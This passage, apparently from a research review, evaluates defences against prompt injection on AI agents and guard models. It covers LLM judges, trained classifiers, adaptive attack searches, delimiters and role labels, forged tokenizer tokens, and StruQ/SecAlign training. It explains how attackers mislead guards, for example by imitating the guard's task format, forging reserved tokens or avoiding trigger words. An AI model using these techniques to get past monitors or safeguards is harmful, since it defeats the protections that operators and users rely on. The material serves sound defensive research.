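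Wu and Maslowski used 5,000 entries from the LLMail-Inject email challenge as attacks. Gemma caught 96% of them as a single judge and 74% as a court, while Llama dropped from 60% to 15%. Only Phi improved, from 17% to 26%. All three models caught fewer attacks as a court on a separate collection of jailbreaks. They give two different figures for Gemma's court on that collection, 65% and 83%, both well below the single judge's 99%.

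Wu and Maslowski noticed that the single judge often settled on an answer in its first sentences, while the court's judge weighed both sides. They suggest that this made the court slower to accuse. Alternatively, the defence model may always produce some innocent reading of an attack, and a small judge model may be unable to tell a strained reading from a plausible one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

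Their sample is also weak evidence about skilled attackers, because it came from all of the challenge's submissions, most of which had failed. The researchers picked models they considered strong enough to resist injection, but they didn't test this separately. In a court, all three models read the attacker's text, and the judge also reads the arguments that the other two wrote after reading it.

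### Judges with a time limit

A guard on a live chatbot has to answer within a second or two, and Le and colleagues designed the guard prompt for Singapore's public-service chatbots around this limit. The model must first strip away any fictional, academic or technical framing to identify the underlying request. It must then categorise the request, rate its possible harm, criticise its own draft verdict, and give a final verdict with a confidence level. Software converts the verdict and confidence into a score from 0 to 1 and flags any request that scores above 0.5.

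The counts below follow from the precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that are flagged) that Le and colleagues report for their 929 prompts. The last two rows show models trained for safety checks, for comparison.

| Guard | Seconds per prompt | Missed, of 159 attacks | Flagged, of 770 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.5 | 21 | 30 |
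| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 2.0 | 13 | 37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.7 | 27 | 15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.0 | 34 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.9 | 17 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.5 | 42 | 15 |
| PromptGuard | 0.04 | 134 | 37 |

The times come from different services and hardware, so small differences mean little. No judge was best on every measure. GPT-5.1 raised only three false alarms, but it missed more attacks than any other judge in the table and took four seconds. Letting the models reason internally before answering didn't improve any model's balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

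Attacks made up 17% of these prompts. If only one in 1,000 were an attack, as in the earlier mailbox example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's precision would fall from 82% to about 2%, and GPT-5.1's from 98% to about 17%.

Le and colleagues then combined the judges. Each judge *i* gives a score *sᵢ*, and the system flags a prompt if the weighted sum Σ*wᵢsᵢ* exceeds a threshold. They chose the weights and threshold on four-fifths of the data, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times so that every prompt served once as test data. They compared combinations by F1, a measure that counts both kinds of error:

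F1 = 2 × caught attacks / (2 × caught attacks + false alarms + missed attacks).

The best single judge, GPT-5.1, had an F1 of 0.880. Adding GPT-5 mini raised this to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as well raised it to 0.901. Six of the ten possible pairs did worse than their better judge alone, and every group of four did worse than its best three judges. The gains are also small. With only 159 attacks, catching one more raises GPT-5.1's F1 by about 0.004, so the best pair's advantage amounts to roughly four prompts. These results fit Yang's finding that judges tend to miss the same things.

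All of these attacks were messages that a chatbot's own user might type. An injection hidden in an email or a web page can look quite different, so the error rates may not apply to a content guard for an agent.

Le and colleagues also compared their guard prompt with OpenAI Guardrails, a toolkit that asks a general-purpose model for a verdict and a confidence score. Their prompt had a higher F1 with every model they tried. In October 2025 HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, reported that prompt injection could mislead the toolkit's model and get attacks past it.

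### OpenAI's hijacking test of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models for guard work, starting from its general gpt-oss models. They reason about a written policy and label content according to it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a direct test of hijacking. The system message forbids the model to output a certain phrase unless a secret condition holds, and the user message is an attempt to make the model output it anyway. A higher score means that the model followed the system message more often.

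OpenAI had trained both safeguard models to put system messages above user messages, but they were easier to hijack than the general models they came from. The larger one scored 0.728, against 0.780 for its general counterpart, and the smaller one scored 0.512, against 0.639. They also did worse than the general models when a system or developer message told them not to output a phrase. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain these results.

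The same training made the models better at the guard's task. In OpenAI's internal test, a model had to label a text under several policies at once, and any mistake counted as a failure. The larger model's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.3% and the smaller one's from 32.1% to 43.6%. Better classification should reduce evasion, but these models were also easier to hijack after the training.

The hijacking test used an ordinary chat setting, but OpenAI recommends the models only for classifying content under a policy. The scores therefore don't measure how often an email could hijack a safeguard model during classification. They do measure how well a model keeps following the operator when other text in the prompt contradicts the operator's instructions, which a prompted guard needs to do.

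### What a fixed set of attacks can show

Almost all of these tests used a fixed list of attacks, and a guard's results can change completely from one list to another. In *PromptSleuth* (2025), known-answer detection missed every attack in a set of medium difficulty and raised no false alarms. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which uses long research papers, CVs and emails, it caught every attack but also flagged every harmless document. *LongPIBench* used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the detection model, and a model of that size may fail to repeat the secret after a long text.

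How well a prompted judge scores also depends on the measure. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared one with several trained detectors on a mixture of existing test sets. The judge was best at ranking attacks above harmless texts. But when each detector's threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless texts, none caught more than 12.5% of the attacks. The mixture was 88% attacks, and some of its sources contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so these figures don't show how the detectors would perform on a real mailbox.

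A public test set can also end up in a guard's training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluated fifteen detectors. To avoid this problem for one of its prompted judges, it used a Llama model whose training data ended in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo's release. The cutoff date rules out prior exposure more firmly than a check for memorised text.

Even so, a fixed set of attacks is a good way to find weak guards. PromptGuard missed most of the attacks in the Singapore test, and an attacker who knew the guard could do at least as well. A fixed set also allows a fair comparison of two guard prompts, as in Shi and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 with and without a definition.

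If a guard lets through none of 629 independent attacks, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.5%. But many of AgentDojo's 629 scenarios share a user task or an attacker's goal, so they aren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger. More importantly, this bound applies only to new attacks drawn from the same source, so it puts no upper limit on an adaptive attacker's success rate.

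Most fixed tests don't show whether a guard failed through evasion or hijacking. An operator needs to know which happened, because better examples in the guard prompt might correct a misjudgement but would do little to help a guard that is judging the wrong text.

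## Tests of trained classifiers and of attackers who adapt

Trained classifiers are largely immune to hijacking because they have no guard prompt, and so no instructions for the stranger's text to override. Attackers can still evade them, and researchers who adapted their attacks to particular classifiers have evaded most of them.

### How an encoder scores a text

Many injection detectors are encoders, models that turn a text into vectors instead of writing more text. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built theirs on DeBERTa, an encoder from Microsoft. When the stranger's email arrives, such a classifier works as follows:

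1. A tokenizer splits the email into tokens, puts a special token at the front and looks up a vector for each token.
2. Layer by layer, attention combines information from all the positions.
3. A last layer turns the vector at the front position into two numbers, *z*ₐ for "attack" and *z*ₕ for "harmless".
4. The score is *s* = exp(*z*ₐ) / (exp(*z*ₐ) + exp(*z*ₕ)), which lies between 0 and 1.
5. The gateway flags the email if *s* exceeds the operator's threshold.

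Li and Liu trained their classifier on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. Training adjusts the weights until harmless texts score near 0 and injections near 1.

Willison's argument relied on a detector whose instructions share a prompt with the attacker's text. An encoder has no such instructions, because its task is built into its weights. If the email orders the classifier to answer "harmless", those are just more words to score, and they may even raise the score. Nor can the email get the classifier to judge some other text instead, since there is only one text and all of it counts towards the score. (InjecGuard takes at most 512 tokens at a time, though, so an operator has to split longer emails.)

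But the stranger writes every word the score depends on. To evade the classifier, they need a text that scores below the threshold and still redirects the agent. Training doesn't rule this out, because the classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, and that may be something superficial. Li and Liu found, for example, that a ProtectAI detector flagged a programmer's harmless question about whether to ignore a warning, and that it put most of its attention on the word "ignore". An attacker can exploit the same shortcut by avoiding such words.

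### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Following a standard from computer security, the researchers assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They don't consider a defence robust if any attack by such an attacker succeeds reliably. Passing this test would show only that a serious attempt to break the defence had failed, not that the defence was secure.

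Four of the defences were detectors: ProtectAI's classifier, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are encoders trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, while Model Armor is proprietary. The researchers placed each in front of an agent in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An automated search proposed texts, tried them on the guarded agent and revised them using the results, which included the detector's verdict and confidence score. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the attack succeeded if any of them made the agent carry out the attacker's task.

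These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a single well-known template from AgentDojo.

| Guard | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
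| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PromptGuard hardly interfered with either the agent's work or the attacks. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed about half as many user tasks with it as without a guard, so some of its resistance may come from blocking more of everything. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more resistant detectors would hold up as well at a false positive rate that operators could accept.

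The results also depended on the agent. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios when there was no guard. That success rate fell to 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor, stayed at 75% with PromptGuard, and was 81% with ProtectAI. The ProtectAI figures leave out some attack goals that the detector's redactions made impossible.

A success rate of 90% means that in nine scenarios out of ten, at least one of up to 800 attempts worked, not that nine malicious emails in ten get through. A stranger who can send only one email and never learns what happened to it is much less likely to succeed. However, the three encoders are publicly available, so a stranger can practise on a copy without the operator noticing, though they would also need an agent similar to the employee's.

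MELON, another of the defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the untrusted text. With a Llama model as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. The researchers also got past DataSentinel, the trained version of known-answer detection, in every case they tried.

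They then held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who together beat every challenge. Both the participants and the automated search attempted 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario that the search attempted once. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

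The participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know that a defence might be present. They knew less than a full adaptive attacker would and still succeeded, though in some cases rarely. With GPT-5 as the agent behind ProtectAI's detector, the share of submissions that succeeded rounds to 0.0%.

### Why fixed and adaptive scores diverge

A test on a fixed set measures how a detector does on average against attacks that somebody has already written. An adaptive test asks whether the attacker can find any text that works. Suppose that each new attempt has an independent probability *p* of passing the detector and redirecting the agent. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

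1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 1%, this comes to 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.9% after 800. A persistent attacker can therefore succeed in almost every scenario against a defence that stops 99% of attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, because the attacker learns from failures. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack in every scenario with Gemini, but the search typically needed only 46 queries in the scenarios where it succeeded.

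Fixed attacks also tend to resemble the known attacks in these encoders' training data. Nasr and colleagues report that many of the texts that got past the detectors were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intent to override the user. Out of context, such a text looks like ordinary office mail, so an operator who lowers the threshold far enough to catch it will start to flag real office mail as well.

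### Harmless text with suspicious words

To measure this cost, Li and Liu built NotInject, the collection of harmless texts that appeared in the CourtGuard tests. They ranked words by frequency in a harmless collection and in a collection of attacks, and computed for each word *w*

Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*_harmless(*w*) − *R*_attack(*w*).

The most frequent word has rank 1, so a large positive difference marks a word that is common in attacks and rare elsewhere. A language model and three people removed irrelevant words from the list. The language model then wrote 339 sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked that all were harmless.

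PromptGuard flagged 336 of the 339 sentences. Two other open detectors flagged about 95%, and ProtectAI's detector flagged 43%. The guards that flagged few of these sentences tended to miss attacks. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, flagged one sentence but caught only 28% of the attacks in a separate test, while PromptGuard caught 97%. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, flagged 12% of the sentences and caught 53% of the attacks.

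Li and Liu also tried to remove the shortcut. They gave their trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so each one it flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 36% to 13%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76% to 77%.

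The researchers later published this detector as PIGuard, which resisted attacks best in *The Attacker Moves Second*. That result would make sense if detectors that rely on single words are easy to evade, but PIGuard's heavy blocking could also explain it.

More recent work suggests that extra training of this kind doesn't carry over well to other harmless texts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a DeBERTa classifier that reached an F1 of 0.988 on held-out data and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts there. But it flagged 31% of another 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that touched on subjects such as security or system prompts.

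Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds on three kinds of classifier, and no threshold kept any classifier's F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. In one version of the DeBERTa classifier, about a third of the difficult harmless texts scored 0.9 or higher, so even a threshold of 0.9 would still flag them. Training on more harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on sentences the researchers had written themselves, but the false positive rate on prompts from the public collections stayed far above 10%.

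Even a simple list of suspicious phrases had this weakness. It caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test and flagged 23% of the difficult harmless texts. Shire and Kim chose these texts to provoke false alarms, so the false-alarm rates don't predict those for an average mailbox. They are a better guide to the mailbox of a security team, whose members often write about attacks.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

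In the earlier mailbox example, one message in 1,000 carried an attack. Now suppose that attacks are ten times rarer, and a guard scans 100,000 documents, of which 10 contain injections. It detects 95% of injections and flags 1% of harmless documents. On average it will raise

10 × 0.95 + 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 9.5 + 999.9,

or about 1,010 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are real. In general, if a share π of documents contain injections, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

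π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 10,500.

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) evaluated detectors with this problem in mind. Instead of using the usual threshold of 0.5, they set the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate, then measured how many attacks the detector caught. Their own detector, also called PromptShield, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they fine-tuned as a classifier. The first two columns below give their results, and the others apply those results to the 100,000 documents.

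| False positive rate | Attacks detected | Injections caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 8.8 | 500 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 6.5 | 100 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 4.8 | 50 | 8.7% |

At the strictest setting, the guard misses more than half of the injections, and more than 90% of its alarms are still false. Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. An operator might tolerate 50 extra requests for confirmation but not 50 lost emails from customers.

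Older detectors did far worse on the same data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, PromptGuard caught 9.4% of attacks, InjecGuard caught 6.6%, and one version of ProtectAI's detector caught none. A common summary measure, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, can mislead about performance at such low false positive rates. PromptGuard scored 0.87 on that measure and InjecGuard 0.77, but at a false positive rate of 1%, PromptGuard caught only 13% of attacks while InjecGuard caught 20%.

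PromptShield's own figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, and they say in hindsight that they should have used separate data. The training and test attacks also shared some basic patterns, though their wording differed. The researchers left out attacks produced by automated optimisation because these are expensive to make. The table therefore doesn't show how many of the 10 injections the guard would catch if their author had adapted to it. The number of false alarms would stay the same, because it depends only on the harmless documents.

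### Detectors in 2026

The newest trained detectors do very well on fixed attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected 38,675 web pages containing injections, most of them injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites. They matched each page with a copy that lacked the injection and used these pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters. For an attacked page *x*⁺ and its clean copy *x*⁻, training minimises

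½[BCE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + λ Softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻)).

Here *f* is the classifier's raw score, and BCE is the usual classification loss, which is small when the score fits the label. The last term, weighted by λ, is large unless the attacked page outscores its copy by about *m* or more. Since the two pages differ only in the injection, the classifier can't tell them apart by topic or layout.

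On HTML pages, BrowseSafe-Guard had an F1 of 0.983 and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. On two other text versions of the same pages, its F1 was about 0.93 and it flagged 6% to 7% of clean pages. The best prompted model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had an F1 of about 0.91 and flagged 14% to 15%. Even at 1.35%, the 100,000 documents would produce about 1,350 false alarms.

Chen and colleagues' collection method selected injections that are easier to detect than the full range of attacks on the web. A page from a real website could enter the collection only if the browser's existing detector had flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns. Three language models then voted twice each on whether it contained an injection, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of the six votes agreed. This process would probably have excluded injections that can evade detectors.

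Chen and colleagues also measured how adaptation affects injections of this kind, using seven agents without a guard, in 1,024 tasks. In their original wording, the injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When a program could revise them in up to 64 attempts, using the agent's responses, they succeeded in 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five. A detector's score on the original wording is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect the revised versions.

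An attack adapted only to the agent may also get past a detector. *MUZZLE* (2026) ran an automated search for injections that worked on web agents, with no detector present, and then tested those injections on several detectors, including those from ProtectAI, versions of PromptGuard and Llama Guard, and DataSentinel. Overall, the detectors performed poorly.

Studies use the word "adaptive" for different kinds of tests. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes its attacks as adaptively strengthened, but the attacker saw only how the target model behaved, never the detectors' scores. Only 53 of the 2,000 attacks on one model and 234 of the 2,000 on the other were adapted replacements. A detector that does well in this test has faced a much weaker attacker than the detectors in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

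*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tests a detector against an attacker with full access to it. The detector reads the activations of a small language model instead of the text. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught every plain injection but only 48% of those optimised against it. The same optimised attacks lowered the detection rate of ProtectAI's text classifier only slightly, from 62.5% to 60%.

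This somewhat supports combining detectors that work in different ways, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recommends. An attacker would then have to evade all of them with the same text. But the attacker in that experiment tried to evade only one of the two detectors. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still succeeded against a combination of several guardrails.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract embedded secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that survived was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter has an easier task than a content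 guard if it is given the secrets to look for in advance.

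## Experiments on marking where untrusted content begins and ends

A guard that recognises attacks by their wording has to keep up with attackers who change the wording. Another approach is to mark where untrusted text begins and ends, so that the model treats everything inside the marks as material to process, even if it contains instructions. The marks range from ordinary quotation marks to tokens that no email can contain. Most of the experiments used models that answer questions or act as agents, but a guard built on a language model also needs marks, because it has to distinguish the text it should judge from the rest of its input.

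### Plain and random delimiters

The simplest mark is a delimiter, an ordinary string such as a row of quotation marks that the framework puts before and after the email. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tested this in *StruQ* on Llama-7B, a small open model, using their strongest hand-written attack. The attack succeeded 96% of the time without delimiters and 85% with them. It succeeded 83% of the time with a warning before the data, and 39% with a reminder of the real task after the data.

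Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, ran a wider comparison with 2,000 questions and injections in the retrieved text. On Llama 3, delimiters cut the success rate of the simplest attack from 11% to 2%, but an attack combining several techniques still succeeded 78% of the time, down from 86%. On Qwen2, the combined attack always succeeded, with or without delimiters. The researchers also tested spotlighting, a 2024 proposal by Hines and colleagues that marks the untrusted area with special symbols. It lowered the combined attack's success rate to 57% on Llama 3 and made no difference on Qwen2. (The spotlighting figures for a third model, Llama 3.1, are identical to Qwen2's, which looks like a copying mistake.) Here too, a reminder of the task after the retrieved text worked better than any mark, cutting the combined attack's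 success rate to 21% on Llama 3 and 35% on Qwen2.

A stranger who knows the delimiter can put a copy of it in the email to make the marked area seem to end early. The gateway can prevent this by drawing a new random delimiter for every message, or by using a tag that carries an authentication code. Kanwat tested a random delimiter on Shieldstral, the small guard model that he had misled into judging the wrong text. Shieldstral flagged 75 harmful requests when it read them alone, but cleared all 75 when he added text that imitated the format of its task. With a random delimiter around the content, it still cleared 93%.

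Kanwat predicted before the test that altering the format-like characters in the content would stop the attack, but with two ways of altering them, the attack still succeeded 88% and 91% of the time. The random delimiter failed even though nobody could have guessed it. Shieldstral had not been trained to recognize this delimiter as marking the text it should judge.

### Role labels

Chat templates mark the boundary more strongly because they put the operator's instructions and the content in separate messages with different roles. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy in the system message and the content in a user message, and OpenAI trained the model to prioritize the system message over the user message.

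In Kanwat's tests, this did not ensure that the guard judged the right text. One imitation of the guard's task format, which he chose before the test, led it to pass 72% of the harmful items it otherwise flagged, and the most successful of 52 variants led it to pass all of them. Text that only gave the guard an order worked much less often, getting at most 6% passed in the same test and 20% in a smaller check on 30 requests. The training may therefore have helped the guard resist orders.

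This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's wording can outweigh its role label. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites related work by Zihao Wang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that fine-tuned models identify roles through shortcuts, such as the type of task and how close a passage is to the start of the input.

Training a model to prioritize messages by role stops simple attacks on some models. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) put injections into tool messages for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had reportedly trained this way. An attack that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded 1% of the time. They couldn't try their strongest attacks, which require access to a model's weights.

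### Keeping reserved tokens out of the content

Role markers and boundary tokens are useless as a security measure if the stranger can write them. Many systems allow this, because of how they turn text into tokens:

1. The framework joins the instructions and the email into one string, with the template's markers written out as text.
2. The tokenizer searches the string for these markers and replaces each one with its reserved token.
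3. It splits the rest of the string into ordinary tokens.

At the second step, the tokenizer has no record of who wrote which part. If the email contains the text of a marker, the tokenizer converts it to the same reserved token as the framework's own marker. The markers for open models are public, so an attacker can look them up.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, define what a safe system needs. Let *C* be the set of reserved tokens that the template uses, and let *E*(*t*) be the tokens that the software produces from a piece of content *t*. The markers are unforgeable if

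*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t*,

which means that no content, however an attacker writes it, can produce a reserved token.

One approach is to delete the markers' text from the content before tokenizing it, but this damages harmless messages that discuss markers. Yang and colleagues gave models 200 tasks that depended on such text, for example copying part of a log. The models got 2% right when the software deleted the markers and 60% when the markers reached them as ordinary text. Deletion could also cause a content guard and the agent to read different messages, if the gateway deletes markers only from the guard's copy of an email.

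The usual advice is to switch on a setting in Hugging Face's software that splits reserved markers in the content into ordinary tokens. But the setting covers only the tokens that a model's publisher has declared "special", and publishers often leave some out. Yang and colleagues checked 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded chat models. Content could produce a reserved token in all of them by default, and in 56.6% with the setting on. The tokens most often left uncovered mark tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models use. The gap is serious for an email assistant because a stranger's message arrives as a tool result.

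Some guard models have the same problem. Kanwat found that, with the setting on, content could still produce 12 of the 26 added tokens in Qwen3Guard's tokenizer and 242 of the 249 in ShieldGemma's. It could produce none of the added tokens in Shieldstral's or Llama Guard 3's. An operator who wants to use boundary tokens therefore has to check the model's tokenizer first.

Yang and colleagues propose encoding content with a copy of the tokenizer whose table for recognising reserved markers is empty. The framework encodes the email with this copy and inserts the template's reserved tokens by number. No text in the email can then produce a reserved token, and every character still reaches the model. On inputs without attacks, this method produced the same tokens as standard encoding for all five models tested.

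### How much a forged token adds

Blocking reserved tokens leaves the text of the marker in place, so an attack that imitates a marker may still work. Zhan and colleagues measured how much of the attack's success depends on the reserved tokens. They gave each model the same injected text twice, once with the markers encoded as reserved tokens and once with the markers split into ordinary tokens. Splitting also makes the input longer, so they ran a control that added the same number of tokens elsewhere. The control changed the results by less than two percentage points.

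The table shows how often the agent called the attacker's harmful tool. For the last column, the researchers tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings of the markers on each model, none of which produced a reserved token, and then tested the best one on separate cases.

| Model | Reserved tokens | Same text, ordinary tokens | Best alternative found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 92.2% |
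| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 81.2% |

On three of the four models, most of the attack's success disappeared when ordinary tokens replaced the reserved ones. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which seems to have inferred from the text alone that a new message was meant to have begun. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it acted, the attack's success rate with ordinary tokens fell to 36%.

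But the last column shows that an adaptive attacker can regain most of the success that the tokenizer prevents. Zhan and colleagues traced a reserved token's influence to its embedding vector. When they replaced this vector in Llama with that of the most similar ordinary token, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time. A tokenizer that keeps the reserved token out of the content still can't exclude every ordinary token that the model treats similarly.

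Yang and colleagues tested imitated message boundaries on Llama-3.1-8B. When they added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with reserved tokens and 50.0% without them. That gap of 48 points is close to the 58 that Zhan and colleagues found. Without the added sentence, the rates were 100% and 99.7%. The attack only had to make the model print a certain string, which was so easy that there was almost no room for a difference. An earlier study by Deng and colleagues reported no effect from splitting markers, and Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the same kind of ceiling.

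The added sentence cut the success rate of a plain injection, with no imitated boundary, to 4.1% on Llama. It did not protect gpt-oss-20b, on which every attack tested still succeeded at least 98% of the time. Removing reserved tokens sometimes helped the attacker. Without the added sentence, one kind of imitation succeeded 47% of the time on average with standard tokenization and 68% when reserved tokens were removed. A secure tokenizer guarantees that the boundary is real, but an imitation of it may still influence the model.

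Zhan and colleagues also compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In every pair, reserved markers had more influence on the tuned version's choice between the attacker's tool and the user's. During tuning, reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries, which may be how the model learns to treat them as a sign that a new instruction has started.

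### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ combines reserved tokens with training that teaches a model what they mean. The application passes its instruction and the data separately to ordinary software, which deletes any reserved markers from the data and then joins the two parts, with reserved tokens marking the start of each. The model is trained with a variant of instruction tuning. Half of the training examples are normal, and most of the others contain an extra instruction in the data, taken from another example, which the correct answer ignores.

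With Llama-7B, the success rate of the strongest hand-written attack fell from 96% to 0%, and the quality of the model's ordinary answers did not change noticeably. Attacks that a program optimised against the model succeeded more often, and one that used the model's weights still worked 58% of the time, down from 97%. That attack needed about 256,000 queries for each text, so the 58% shows what a very well-equipped attacker could do and shouldn't be expected of a typical email.

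Chen and colleagues also trained versions with ordinary text as delimiters, and kept a filter that removed exact copies of the delimiters from the data. Attacks using the best imitation of a delimiter succeeded 1% of the time, the same as with reserved tokens. Plain quotation marks had barely helped a model without this training, so the training probably accounts for most of the improvement. Reserved tokens gave slightly better answers, but only if each token's vector was initially set to that of the word it replaced. The training was too short for the model to learn a new token's meaning from scratch.

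SecAlign changed what the model learns from the contaminated examples. StruQ's training only makes the right answer more likely. SecAlign's also makes the attacker's answer less likely. For a contaminated input *x*, let *y*⁺ be the answer to the operator's instruction and *y*⁻ the answer to the injected one. The training minimises

−log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)]).

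Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the probability of *y*⁺ relative to *y*⁻ rises above what it was in the original model.

With no defence, the strongest optimised attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time on two instruction-tuned models. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%. The researchers reported no loss in the quality of ordinary answers.

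*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), written a year after SecAlign by some of the same researchers, found that SecAlign's training made agents much worse at completing users' tasks. The training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so a 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last instead of learning to use the mark. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request. The model completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's user tasks, down from 59.8% before the training.

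Their revised method puts about half of the injections at the start of the data and trains the model on its own answers instead of an older model's. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original model. With only the first change, it still completed just 15.5% of the tasks. They also give untrusted content a separate message role, called "input".

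*May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents attacks that exploit a model's architecture to break defences based on fine-tuning. It also describes SecAlign's near-perfect record against earlier optimised attacks.

A more radical change to the model can reduce its accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested a released model that uses ASIDE, which rotates the vector of every token in the data. None of their four kinds of attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a version without the rotation.

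### Five guards and an imitated task

Kanwat applied the combination of boundary tokens and training to guards in his preprint of October 2026. He first measured how vulnerable five guards were. Text imitating the format of the guard's task could make each of them pass harmful content that it flagged when shown that content alone. The last column below shows the most successful of 52 kinds of attack, which he identified after seeing the results. The column before it is the fairer measure because it shows an attack he chose before the test.

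| Guard | Harmful items flagged without attack | Cleared under the fixed attack | Cleared under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 300 of 600 | 71.7% | 99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 374 of 600 | 100% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma | 168 of 600 | 73.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard | 536 of 600 | 81.7% | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 113 of 200 | 71.7% | 100% |

The evidence for hijacking is strongest for Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, whose verdicts followed the substitute text. On Llama Guard 3, harmless text that didn't imitate anything cleared 41% of the flagged items, so hijacking doesn't explain all of its failure.

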